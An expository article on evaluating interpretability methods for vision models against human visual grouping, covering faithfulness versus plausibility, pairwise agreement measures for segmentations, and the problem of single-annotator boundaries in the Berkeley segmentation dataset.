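# Using human judgements of visual grouping to evaluate interpretability methods for vision models

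## What it means to test an explanation against human perception

An interpretability method shows people what a computer vision model, or a part of it, responds to. Many of these methods produce a picture. Suppose a model labels a photograph "dog", and a method colours the pixels that counted most towards that label, which cover the dog's head and some of the grass beside it. Most people asked whether this is a good explanation would approve of the head and doubt the grass, because they know what a dog looks like but can't see the computation behind the label. If the model did use the grass, the coloured grass is the most informative part of the picture.

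Researchers use human judgements to evaluate explanations because explanations are meant for people to use. The conclusions researchers can draw depend on the question they ask people and on what they compare the answers with.

### Patches, features and heatmaps

A vision model takes an image's pixels and returns an output, such as a class label. Many current models are vision transformers, which cut the image into a grid of small square patches. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) studied six such models, which use 196 or 256 patches per image. For each patch, the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates it layer by layer with information from the other patches. By the last layer, the activations for a patch on a dog's ear depend on much more than the ear's pixels. Older convolutional networks also produce a grid of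 activations, so most of the methods below have versions for both kinds of model.

A feature is a unit or direction in these activations that researchers treat as representing one thing, such as fur or a wheel. Single units are often a poor choice because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a patch's activations into a much longer list, with one entry for each feature in a dictionary and nearly every entry zero. It then approximately reconstructs the original activations from that list. Colin and colleagues used dictionaries ten times as long as the list of activations, which gave 7,680 features for most of their models, and kept only the 38 strongest features for each patch.

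According to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), sparse autoencoder features often correspond to an object part, a texture or an element of a scene. But some have no clear location in the image, and showing the patches where they are most active may mislead. A label such as "fur" is therefore a guess until someone checks it, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats features as hypotheses to test in controlled experiments.

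A heatmap is an image overlay showing which pixels an attribution method counts as important to the model's output. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, starts from a late layer of the network, where the activations form a stack of coarse maps of the image. For each map, it calculates how strongly a small increase in the activations would raise the score for a class such as "dog", averages this over all positions, and uses the average as the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to cover the photograph. Some other methods hide parts of the image and record how far the score falls. Different methods typically give different heatmaps for the same model and photograph, so if a heatmap for a photograph of a dog highlights the grass, the cause may be the method rather than the model.

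### Three kinds of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by whether people take part and how realistic their task is.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations while doing the real task. For a system meant to support diagnosis, doctors make diagnoses using its explanations, and researchers compare their performance with a reasonable baseline. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, consider this the strongest evidence of success when researchers do it properly. This kind of evaluation is also slow and expensive.

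Human-grounded evaluation tests a method with ordinary people on a simplified task. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, recruited crowd workers to choose between two programs that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. One program was more accurate on the original test data (94.0% against 88.6%), partly because it relied on accidents of the data such as authors' names, but it was less accurate on newly collected web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Choosing by test accuracy alone would have led to the wrong program, but workers who saw which words each program relied on were good at picking the one that did better on the new pages. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe other formats, in which people choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change in the input to change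 the output.

Functionally grounded evaluation uses a computed score as a proxy for human judgement, without involving people. For example, researchers may mask the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest and measure how far the model's accuracy drops. Such tests require few resources and are repeatable, but Doshi-Velez and Kim regard them as most appropriate once human experiments have validated the class of models or the property that the score measures. They also want the simplified human tasks to be based on real ones.

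Asking people which parts of a photograph belong together is a very cheap form of human-grounded evaluation because almost anyone can answer. However, the result may not carry over to specialist tasks, such as a radiologist reading a scan.

### Visual grouping

Visual grouping means seeing some parts of an image as belonging together and as separate from the rest. In *Laws of Organization in Perceptual Forms*, a founding text of Gestalt psychology, Wertheimer (1923) observed that a person looking out of a window sees a house, trees and sky, not 327 separate shades of brightness and colour. He then used simple drawings to isolate the principles of grouping. In a row of dots with gaps of alternately 3 and 12 millimetres, people see pairs of dots across the narrow gaps (proximity). When the gaps are equal but the colours differ, people group dots of the same colour (similarity). Where lines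 meet, people see the branch that continues smoothly as part of the same line (good continuation), and they tend to favour arrangements that form enclosed shapes (closure). In the photograph of the dog, similar fur and a continuous outline lead people to group the head with the body and separate both from the grass.

These principles can reinforce or oppose one another. *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception*, a review by Wagemans, Elder and colleagues (2012), reports that the effects of proximity and similarity add up when both act on the same pattern of dots. Grouping also depends on more than the image. Wertheimer found that people may group the same row of dots differently depending on which rows they saw just before, and he accepted that habit has some influence too. Anyone who collects grouping judgements as data has to account for these influences and measure how far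 two people's answers agree.

### Three uses of human judgement

Studies of vision models use human judgements to score a method's output against people's answers, to measure how closely a model's representations match human perception, or to test directly whether people understand a feature or a model. Participants may get similar instructions in all three cases, but the results support different conclusions.

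In a test with an answer key, people mark an image and researchers score the method by how well its output matches the marks. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, had ten crowd workers per image outline the areas that best explained the object in it. The researchers merged the outlines into a graded mask, with higher values where more workers agreed, and used the masks to score Grad-CAM heatmaps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs. Separately, 200 people rated the heatmaps from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated moderately with the scores from the graded masks (0.43) and more weakly with scores from a plain outline of the whole animal (0.27). One likely reason is that the workers favoured the faces of living things, a preference that a plain outline cannot reflect.

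The raters also judged heatmaps more harshly for missing part of the animal than for spilling onto the background, so they might well have accepted the dog with its patch of grass. But Mohseni and colleagues had trimmed every mask in the answer key to the exact outline of the animal, so colour on the grass counted as an error whatever the model had used. They acknowledge that their benchmark assumes the heatmap represents the model correctly and does not test this.

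One kind of study compares a model's activations directly with human perception, without testing an explanation. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) placed two dots on a photograph and asked 72 students to press a button to indicate whether the dots lay on the same object. They used response times to measure how hard the grouping was, then tried to predict those times from the model's activations at the two dots. If the prediction succeeds, the activations contain something like the object structure that people see. Reaction times cannot show whether the model uses that structure when it outputs "dog".

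In a test of understanding, the model's responses are the correct answers, and people try to match them. Colin and colleagues showed participants images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps marking where the feature responded. Participants then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image, or described the feature in their own words. Asking people whether they felt they understood would have been a poor substitute, because participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which came last of the six models in the clicking task.

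The same approach works for whole models. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) had 1,150 participants study a classifier's outputs, with or without heatmaps, and then predict its output on new images. For a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, Grad-CAM heatmaps improved people's predictions by about a third. For a classifier that confused two species of fox, none of the six attribution methods helped. The researchers favour the explanation that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If a heatmap highlights an ear, for example, people still can't tell whether its pointed tip or its broad base made the difference.

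### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, while plausibility is how well it matches what people expect or find sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), writing about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, objected that researchers often confuse the two. Plausibility is much easier to measure. As *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes, researchers usually compare an explanation with regions or words that people have marked, or simply ask people for their opinion.

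The dog example shows how plausibility and faithfulness can differ. If nearly all the dogs in the training photographs stood on lawns and the other animals did not, the model could learn to recognise dogs mainly by the grass. A heatmap that covers only the head would then be plausible but unfaithful, while one that covers only the grass would be faithful but look like a mistake. The original heatmap covers the head and a bit of grass, and nobody can tell by looking at it whether the method highlighted the grass in error or correctly showed that the model mistakenly relies on it.

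Ribeiro and colleagues built a real model of this sort, the original husky and wolf classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with explanations that highlighted the background. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The sample was small and the students had taken courses in machine learning. Still, the explanations were useful because they looked wrong, and they would have scored very low against an answer key drawn around the animals.

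The opposite failure is harder to notice. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random values, which destroys what the networks have learned, and computed the heatmaps again. The heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular attribution method, hardly changed. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. An outline of a bird looks like a reasonable explanation for the label "bird", so such a method can persuade people. Grad-CAM passed the check, but this shows only that its heatmaps depend on what the network has learned, and they could still misrepresent it.

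More recent work measures both a heatmap's overlap with human annotations and its faithfulness to the model. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a classifier of brain tumours with an added objective that keeps its heatmaps consistent when the scan is cropped or flipped. The hottest point of the heatmap then fell inside the tumour, as outlined by radiologists, in 36.02% of cases, up from 27.24%. To test faithfulness, they removed or restored parts of the image in order of their supposed importance and tracked the model's output. One score improved (from 0.73 to 0.78), another got worse (from 0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better) and a third stayed at 0.57. Overlap can therefore rise without a consistent gain in faithfulness, but the study covers only one dataset and one type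 of network, so it cannot establish how often this happens. The faithfulness scores are also imperfect, because they depend on what replaces the removed pixels and the altered images may be unlike the training data. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which introduces a new heatmap method, also reports overlap and faithfulness side by side, because a faithful map will overlap poorly with the object if the model relies on context.

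Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve any human judgement, because someone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This is hard to dispute when people rate explanations or write the answer key used to score them. The argument is weaker against forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output and their predictions are checked against what it actually produces. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves mention forward simulation as a way to check how well an explanation matches a model's decisions.

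They warn that people's success at a task doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Their example is an imaginary system for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to accept and would do better with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Similarly, people can predict a model's answer without understanding the model if the explanation gives the answer away. Colin and colleagues prevented this in their 2022 experiment by removing the heatmaps before the test, so participants had to rely on what they had learned about the model.

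## How two people's groupings of one image are compared

If people's groupings of an image differ from one another as much as they differ from a model's, the human groupings can't distinguish a good model from a bad one.

Suppose a photograph of a dog on a lawn consists of just six patches. Patches 1 and 2 show the dog's body, patch 3 its head, patch 4 its paws in long grass, and patches 5 and 6 the lawn. Four people group them as follows:

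- A: {1, 2, 3} {4, 5, 6}
- B: {1, 2} {3} {4, 5, 6}
- C: {1, 2, 3, 4} {5, 6}
- D: {1, 2, 3} {4} {5, 6}

A computer stores grouping A as a list of labels, one per patch, perhaps 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. Another person might make the same groups in the opposite order, which gives 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1. Comparing the two lists label by label would show no agreement. The group numbers are arbitrary, so the only meaningful information is which patches share a group.

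People may also divide an image differently without contradicting each other. Martin, Fowlkes and colleagues (2001), in *A Database of Human Segmented Natural Images*, describe a person's perception of a scene as a tree, in which the scene contains a dog and a lawn, the dog contains a head and a body, and so on. Two people with the same tree may stop at different levels. B separates the head from the body and A does not, but both could have the same tree. A and C do conflict, because A puts the paws with the lawn and C puts them with the dog, and no single tree contains both groups.

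### Counting pairs

One way to avoid the naming problem is to compare pairs of patches. Six patches make 15 pairs, and each person either joins a pair (puts both patches in one group) or separates it. The Rand index is the share of pairs that both people treat the same way. A joins six pairs, and B joins four of those six. They agree on these four and on the nine pairs that both separate, so their Rand index is 13/15, or 0.87. A and C agree on joining four pairs and separating six, so their Rand index is 10/15, or 0.67.

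Chance agreement also raises the Rand index. Compared with A, someone who leaves every patch in its own group scores 9/15 despite having grouped nothing. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, generated 10,000 random groupings for each number of groups and compared them with a fixed "true" grouping. The average Rand index rose with the number of groups, so a random answer with seven groups would tend to score higher than one with three.

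The adjusted Rand index corrects for this. Let N be the number of pairs, P and Q the numbers that the two people join, and T the number that both join. If someone shuffled the patches but kept the size of every group, the two people would both join PQ/N pairs on average. The index is

(T − PQ/N) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/N).

For A and B this is (4 − 1.6) / (5 − 1.6), or about 0.71. For A and C it is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or about 0.32. Identical groupings score 1, random groupings score 0 on average, and a score below 0 means less agreement than expected by chance.

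Both indices depend on the sizes of the groups. Warrens and van der Hoef (2022), in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices*, show that the adjusted index mainly reflects agreement on the large groups, while the plain index largely reflects the pairs that neither person joins. Large groups have more influence because a group of n patches contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A sky of 100 patches contains 4,950 pairs and a bird of 10 patches contains 45, so two people could disagree completely about the bird and still score well. To show where people disagree, Warrens and van der Hoef break the overall index down into scores for single groups. In our example, B joins one of the three pairs in A's dog and all three in A's lawn, so B divides A's dog but not A's lawn.

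### Allowing for differences in detail

Martin and colleagues wanted a measure that does not penalise a person for stopping at a different level of the tree. They start by computing an error for each pixel, or here each patch. The error is the share of the patch's group in the first grouping that lies outside its group in the second. For patch 4, A's group is {4, 5, 6} and C's is {1, 2, 3, 4}. Two of A's three patches lie outside C's group, so the error from A to C is 2/3. In the other direction it is 3/4. When one group lies wholly inside the other, the error from the inner group to the outer one is zero.

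The local consistency error takes the smaller of the two errors at each patch and averages the results. The global consistency error averages the errors in each direction over the whole image, then takes the smaller average. The local version therefore lets one person be more detailed about the dog and the other about the lawn, while the global version requires the same person to be more detailed throughout.

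The errors from A to C are 0, 0, 0, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and those from C to A are 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 0 and 0. The local error is (2/3)/6, or about 0.11. The first set has the smaller sum, 4/3, so the global error is (4/3)/6, or about 0.22.

| Groupings compared | Rand | Adjusted Rand | Local error | Global error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (B separates the head) | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C (conflict over the paws) | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
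| B and D (each separates something different) | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.22 |
| A and one group for everything | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and six single patches | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B and D are compatible, since one separates the head and the other separates the paws, while A and C conflict. The adjusted Rand index is almost the same for both pairs, and only the local error distinguishes them.

Because of this tolerance, the groupings in the last two rows, one group for the whole image and one group per patch, both get zero error against A, as they would against any other grouping. Martin and colleagues point out this flaw and found it in their own data, where some segmentations of one image were so coarse that every other segmentation, even of unrelated photographs, counted as a refinement of them. They advise comparing only segmentations with roughly equal numbers of segments. When they tested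 an algorithm, they told it to produce as many segments as the person had drawn. Matching the numbers is harder when comparing two people, whose segment counts for the same image could differ by a factor of ten.

In *Measures of Similarity*, Unnikrishnan and Hebert (2005) found the same trade-off in existing measures, which either penalised refinement or had degenerate cases like these. Reporting the adjusted Rand index beside the local error is a simple safeguard, because the adjusted index is 0 for both degenerate groupings.

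### Overlap between single regions

When the question concerns one region, such as the dog, and both people have outlined it, the usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area both outlines cover divided by the area at least one of them covers. A and C share three of the four patches that either of them includes in the dog, so the score is 3/4. For the lawn it is 2/3. In both cases they disagree about patch 4, but this lowers the score more for the lawn because it is the smaller region.

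The same drawing error lowers the overlap much more for a small object than for a large one. If someone draws a square of 10 by 10 pixels two pixels too far to the right, its overlap with the correct square is 0.67. For a square of 100 by 100 pixels, the same error gives 0.96. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, studied this effect in LVIS, a collection of everyday photographs in which two people marked the objects. They compared overlaps between two people's boxes in the same photograph with overlaps between boxes from different photographs, which can only be accidental. For large objects, the overlap had to reach about 0.51 before a real match was more likely than an accident. For small objects, about 0.02 was enough. A fixed threshold of 0.5, which is common in object detection, would therefore reject many pairs of boxes that mark the same small object.

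### Agreement among many people

The measures so far compare two answers at a time. Krippendorff's alpha gives one agreement score for any number of people, even when some of them have not judged every item. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

Suppose A and C only have to say whether each patch belongs to the dog. A says yes to three patches and C to four, which makes seven yeses and five noes. They disagree on one of the six patches, a rate of 0.17. Two answers drawn at random from the twelve would differ with probability 2 × 7 × 5 / (12 × 11), or 0.53. Alpha is 1 − 0.17/0.53, or about 0.69. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

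This calculation needs labels that mean the same to everyone, such as "dog" and "not dog". For groups with arbitrary names, researchers can apply alpha to the pairs of patches, with "together" and "apart" as the labels. This gives A and C an alpha of 0.34, close to their adjusted Rand index of 0.32. The two values are similar because the adjusted Rand index is equivalent to applying Cohen's kappa, an older measure of agreement between two people, to the pairs.

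A single alpha for a whole image can hide disagreement about small regions. For example, in an image of 10,000 pixels, two people might both mark the same region of 900 pixels, while only one of them also marks five spots of 20 pixels each. They disagree on 1% of the pixels, and alpha is about 0.94, although one person marked only one of the six regions the other marked.

Lu, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Quality Assurance for Crowdsourced Multi-ROI Image Segmentation*, encountered this problem when crowd workers outlined calcium deposits in mammograms. In one example, the image-level alpha between an annotator's marks and the reference marks was 0.73, which is moderate agreement by the usual thresholds, although the annotator had missed many of the regions. Lu and colleagues also computed a localized alpha. They overlaid all the annotations, drew a box around each connected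 region, and calculated alpha inside each box. The average over the boxes in this example was −0.092. With this measure, large areas of shared background no longer raise the score, and a region of more than one pixel that one of two people misses entirely always scores below zero.

They then tested whether low agreement could point expert reviewers to the images that most needed checking. An image counted as needing review mainly if reviewers had commented on it. With all three groups of annotators included, 10% of the first 20 images ranked by image-level alpha needed review, compared with 30% in a random order and 60% and 45% in two box-based rankings. When the researchers left out the group that had worked without feedback, the image-level ranking rose to 75%, and the box-based rankings scored 45% and 70%. The localized alpha therefore worked better when poor annotators were included,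 but not in every setting.

### When annotations must first be matched

Alpha is calculated from a table in which each column is one item that people have judged. When people judge patches or pixels, each patch or pixel is a column. If people outline objects freely, one person may draw five outlines and another seven, so someone has to decide which outlines refer to the same object before calculating alpha.

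KαLOS, the method Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst propose, does this in three steps. It first sets how much two outlines must overlap to count as a possible match, using the comparison of real and accidental overlaps described above. It then matches outlines between people, rejecting pairs with too little overlap and preferring pairs with the same label. The labels matter in cases such as one LVIS photograph, where two people each marked the same animal twice, once as "cow" and once as "calf", so overlap alone could not show which boxes to match. Each set of matched outlines becomes a column in the table. Finally, KαLOS calculates alpha for each image and averages the results.

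*KαLOS finds Consensus* treats an empty cell differently depending on why it is empty. If a person looked at the image and marked nothing, the cell gets the label "no object", which counts as disagreement with anyone who marked one. If the person's job did not include that image or type of object, the cell is missing data and has no effect on the score.

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst obtained an alpha of 0.91 for outlines of the parts of historical document pages. Alpha was at least 0.90 when the required overlap was 0.5 or less, but fell to 0.35 when the required overlap was 0.9. People agreed much more about what was on the page than about exactly where each part ended.

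Four radiologists marked lung nodules in CT scans, and their alpha was only 0.37. Loosening the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.2 made almost no difference. Since "nodule" was the only label, the radiologists must have disagreed mostly about whether a nodule was there at all. The formula may also lower the average. If a scan contains a single candidate and either one or three of the four radiologists mark it, the observed and expected disagreement are both 0.5, so alpha is 0. Scans with a single candidate can therefore score only 1 or 0, so the gap between 0.37 and 0.91 doesn't only reflect how much harder the medical task is.

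There is no known correct value to check an agreement score against, so Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst tested KαLOS on artificial annotations with errors modelled on those of real people, such as missing small objects more often than large ones. The score fell steadily as the errors grew. So far they have validated KαLOS in this way only for object detection, and it can't be used on the many datasets in which only one person annotated each image.

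### What to do with disagreement

Some disagreement comes from misunderstanding the task, and researchers can reduce it before they combine answers. Lu and colleagues gave one group of annotators, who were marking calcium deposits, a pilot phase and regular comments from reviewers. In the main phase, the reviewers accepted 70% of that group's annotations, compared with 14% from a group without this help, which had done slightly better at the start. The groups came from different firms, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. Feedback also suits this task better than visual grouping, because a deposit is either there or not. Comments on how to group a photograph would teach people to group it as the reviewers do.

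The most common way to combine the remaining answers is a majority vote, which keeps a pixel in the region if more than half of the people included it. This gives a single clean outline, but it discards every minority view and can be poor when many annotators are unreliable. Some algorithms estimate the true outline and each person's reliability together. Lu and colleagues note that these algorithms have performed weakly on some benchmarks and can make a model trained on the merged outlines look better than it is.

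Taking a majority vote on each pair of patches can also produce answers that don't form a grouping. Suppose one person puts patches 1, 2 and 3 together, a second separates patch 3 from the other two, and a third separates patch 1. Two of the three people join 1 with 2, and two join 2 with 3, but only one joins 1 with 3. The majority answers therefore put 2 in the same group as both 1 and 3, but put 1 and 3 in different groups, which is impossible. Researchers can instead look for the grouping with the least total disagreement with everyone's answers, but finding it exactly is computationally hard for large images.

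An averaged soft map keeps more information. Each pixel gets the share of people who included it, as in the graded masks that Mohseni and colleagues used to score heatmaps. For groupings, the map can show the share of people who grouped each patch with a chosen patch. If patch 1 is the chosen patch in groupings A, B and C, the shares are 1 for patch 2, 2/3 for patch 3, 1/3 for patch 4, and 0 for the lawn.

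However, an average can't show which answers came from the same person. If half the participants outline the whole dog and half outline only its head, the body gets a value of 0.5. It would get about the same value if every participant included a random half of the body. In the first case, the participants have two coherent views of the image, and a heatmap that covers only the head matches one of them perfectly. The distinction also affects agreement scores. In simulations by Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, six annotators who split three against three scored lower than six who split five against one.

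Keeping every person's answer avoids this loss. The simplest method is to score a model's output against each person's answer separately, then look at the average and the spread. *Toward Objective Evaluation of Image Segmentation Algorithms* (Unnikrishnan, Pantofaru and Hebert, 2007) used a version of the Rand index that compares a segmentation with a set of hand-drawn ones, normalised so that scores can be compared between images.

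*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Multi-Annotator Tendency Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates models that predict each annotator's answers individually. It measures how well a model reproduces the pattern of who agrees with whom, because two models can be equally accurate for single annotators and still get this pattern wrong. The data are judgements of emotions in videos and impressions of street photographs, so the approach is untested on visual grouping.

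Keeping each participant's answers separate also lets researchers estimate the noise ceiling, the highest score a model could be expected to reach, by comparing the answers of one random half of the participants with those of the other.

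## The Berkeley segmentation dataset and the labels only one person drew

The Berkeley segmentation dataset, which dates from 2001, contains several people's hand-drawn divisions of each photograph, so researchers can use it to study how well such drawings work as ground truth. Researchers still score edge detectors against it. *From the Superderivative to a Relative-Gradient Edge Operator* (2026), for example, uses the original Berkeley matching code.

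### How people divided the photographs

Martin and colleagues chose 1,000 photographs of natural scenes, each with at least one recognisable object, and wrote a program for dividing them into segments. To split a segment, the user drew a line around part of it, and the program moved the enclosed pixels into a new segment. Every pixel belonged to exactly one segment. Dividing a photograph accurately into 10 to 20 segments took less than five minutes.

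Martin and colleagues asked people to divide each image into pieces that each represented a distinct thing and were about equally important. People chose the number of pieces themselves, though the researchers suggested that 2 to 20 would be reasonable for any image. The researchers kept the instructions vague on purpose so that differences between the drawings would reflect how people saw the scene, not how they interpreted the task. The first participants were students in a graduate computer vision course, whom the researchers told to work as naive observers.

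The first agreement results came from 150 segmentations of 50 photographs by ten people. Two people's segmentations of the same photograph had an average local consistency error of 7% and a global one of 11%. For segmentations of different photographs, the averages were 30% and 39%. Normalized Cuts, a segmentation algorithm, had errors of 22% and 28% when compared with people's segmentations of the same photographs. Martin and colleagues concluded that people are consistent enough to provide a reliable standard for algorithms.

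These errors are low partly because both measures tolerate differences in detail. The results show that people seldom drew conflicting boundaries, but not why someone left a boundary out. A person who left the dog in one piece may have chosen to treat it as one thing, or may not have bothered to outline the head separately.

### Testing the weak labels

In *Boundary Detection Benchmarking*, Hou, Yuille and Koch (2013) examined the missing boundaries. They used BSDS300, a version of the dataset with 300 photographs and 1,667 boundary maps, which show only the lines between segments. The maps were drawn by 28 people, with five to six maps per photograph. Hou, Yuille and Koch matched the lines in different people's maps, allowing for some imprecise drawing, and calculated what share of the people had drawn each boundary.

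Hou and colleagues call boundaries that only one person drew orphan labels, and boundaries that everyone drew consensus labels. Orphan labels made up roughly 30% of the boundaries (the paper gives both 29.40% and 31.39%), and consensus labels made up 28.99%. The shares were similar in the 200 photographs that later extended the dataset to BSDS500, with 30.58% orphan labels and 30.15% consensus labels.

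*Semantic Amodal Segmentation* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2015) compared single maps from the Berkeley test set with the other people's maps of the same photograph, and 92% of the boundary pixels matched someone else's. The 30% figure therefore does not mean that 30% of a typical person's drawing is idiosyncratic. The two results are compatible if Hou and colleagues counted each boundary once, however many people drew it. They did merge the maps this way in a shorter paper, *A Meta-Theory of Boundary Detection Benchmarks*, which puts the single-person share at 30.88%.

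Hou and colleagues accepted that nearly every line in the dataset follows a real edge in the image. They were concerned that people might have left out other boundaries that were just as good, in which case the benchmark would penalise an algorithm for finding them.

To test this, they compared single-person labels with the supposed false alarms of eight boundary-detection algorithms, meaning boundaries that matched nobody's drawing. They set each algorithm to the threshold that gave its best score, then paired one of its false alarms with a randomly chosen single-person label from the same photograph. Five new participants saw a short section of each boundary marked in red and clicked on the stronger one. The instructions explained that boundaries divide an image into pieces that each represent a distinct thing. Participants could see the clean photograph in a separate window and took about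 five seconds per choice.

In a second version of the test, Hou and colleagues kept only the unanimous labels, found each algorithm's best threshold again and took its false alarms from the new comparison. The two versions, with eight algorithms, 100 photographs and five participants, produced 8,000 responses. A majority of the participants decided the result for each pair.

The algorithm's boundary won 50.17% of the time against single-person labels and 10.82% of the time against unanimous ones. The low second figure is impressive because the false alarms in that version could include boundaries that most but not all of the original annotators had drawn.

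The exact figure of 50.17% means little because the test had only five participants and 100 photographs. The shorter paper reports a smaller test with one algorithm and 100 pairs, in which the algorithm's boundary won 44% of the time. A benchmark counts one boundary in each pair as correct and the other as an error, so both results are far from what it needs. Hou and colleagues point out a more optimistic interpretation, that the algorithms have become as good as some of the people. Even then, single-person labels would do little to distinguish good algorithms from bad ones.

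### How the score rewards weak boundaries

Boundary benchmarks score an algorithm on precision, the share of its boundary pixels that are correct, and recall, the share of human boundary pixels that it finds. The F-measure combines them as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. An algorithm's pixel can match a human one up to about four pixels away in a Berkeley photograph.

The Berkeley rule uses the several human maps of each photograph differently for recall and precision. For recall, it compares the algorithm's boundaries with each person's map, so missing a boundary that six people drew counts six times. For precision, it treats a boundary pixel as correct if it matches any one of the maps, so finding a boundary that only one person drew adds as much to precision as finding one that all six drew.

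Suppose six people each draw a 100-pixel outline of the dog on the lawn. One of them also draws a 100-pixel line where the mown grass meets the long grass. Nobody draws the edge of the dog's shadow, which is also 100 pixels long.

| What the algorithm finds | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog's outline | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| The outline and the line in the grass | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
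| The outline and the edge of the shadow | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

The scores of 1.00 and 0.63 differ only because one person drew the grass line and not the shadow. If only the outline everyone drew counted, both algorithms would score 0.67.

Hou and colleagues call this advantage the precision bonus and argue that it encourages algorithms to output many weak candidates. They rescored nine algorithms while gradually restricting the labels to stronger boundaries. Precision fell by 28.7% on average and recall by only 9%.

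Precision inevitably falls when there are fewer labels to match, so they added a control. They cropped each human map, ignoring its content, until it had as many boundary pixels as the unanimous map. An algorithm that favoured strong boundaries should score higher on the unanimous maps than on the cropped ones. Eight of the nine algorithms did no better, and one of those eight did worse. Retraining that algorithm on unanimous labels didn't help.

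Between 2002 and 2012, the best F-measure among the algorithms in this comparison rose only from 0.65 to 0.71. The treatment of weak boundaries could easily change a score by more than this 0.06 gain.

The same problem affects newer models. *Segment Anything* (2023) introduced a general-purpose segmentation model, SAM, and tested it on BSDS500 without training it on the Berkeley drawings. SAM found more edges than people had drawn, including sensible ones, which lowered its precision. Its F-measure was 0.768, against 0.840 for a leading detector trained on the dataset. According to the paper, trained detectors score higher because they have learned which edges to suppress.

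The trained detector scores 0.840, higher than the 0.81 that Zhu and colleagues report for one person's map scored against the others. The detector can learn which boundaries people typically draw and which they typically leave out, while each person's map also reflects individual choices. The higher score therefore does not show that the detector finds boundaries better than people do.

### Levels of detail or arbitrary omissions

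Martin and colleagues explain the variation as levels of detail in a shared hierarchy. On this view, a boundary that only one person drew is legitimate, but belongs to a level the others did not reach. Hou and colleagues suspect that which boundaries people left out is partly arbitrary, and that the same people might equally well have drawn different ones.

The forced-choice test is relevant to this disagreement. If each person chose one level of detail and applied it to the whole photograph, every boundary they drew should be at least as strong as any they left out. The test compared labels that only one person drew with algorithm boundaries that everyone had left out, including the person who drew the label. Participants should have chosen that person's label most of the time, but they chose it only about half the time.

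People evidently drew some parts of an image in more detail than others. Martin and colleagues allow for this with their local error, which does not penalise a drawing for being detailed in one place and rough in another. But if each person can choose where to add detail, the shared hierarchy no longer explains why the dataset includes one boundary and omits another that is equally strong.

The test isn't decisive, because a boundary's strength can differ from its level in the hierarchy. The edge of the dog's pupil is sharp but belongs to a fine level, while the outline of a dark dog against a dark hedge is faint but belongs to a coarse one. Participants who saw only short sections may have favoured contrast, which would have helped the algorithms. A more direct test would have the same people divide the same photograph twice. Their preferred level of detail should stay much the same, while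 arbitrary omissions should change. The Berkeley data don't allow this, because the software never gave anyone the same photograph twice.

Zhu and colleagues blame the lack of clear guidelines for inconsistencies in the original drawings. They had five to seven people annotate each of the 500 Berkeley photographs again under stricter rules. Annotators had to name every region, label every foreground object above a minimum size, mark which regions lay in front of others and outline the hidden parts of objects. Median agreement on regions rose from 0.425 to 0.723, or to 0.756 for the visible parts alone. Agreement on visible edges rose less, from 0.728 to 0.795.

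This shows that much of the original disagreement was avoidable, but not which changes reduced it. The naming rule limited the level of detail, and the rule about foreground objects discouraged omissions. Zhu and colleagues also used expert workers and sent obvious errors back for correction. Agreement rose, but the new annotations contain fewer visible edges (1.57% of pixels, down from 1.80%). *PASCAL Boundaries* (2015) went further and limited the task to the boundaries of whole objects, so annotators don't have to choose a level of detail, but the boundaries within objects are lost.

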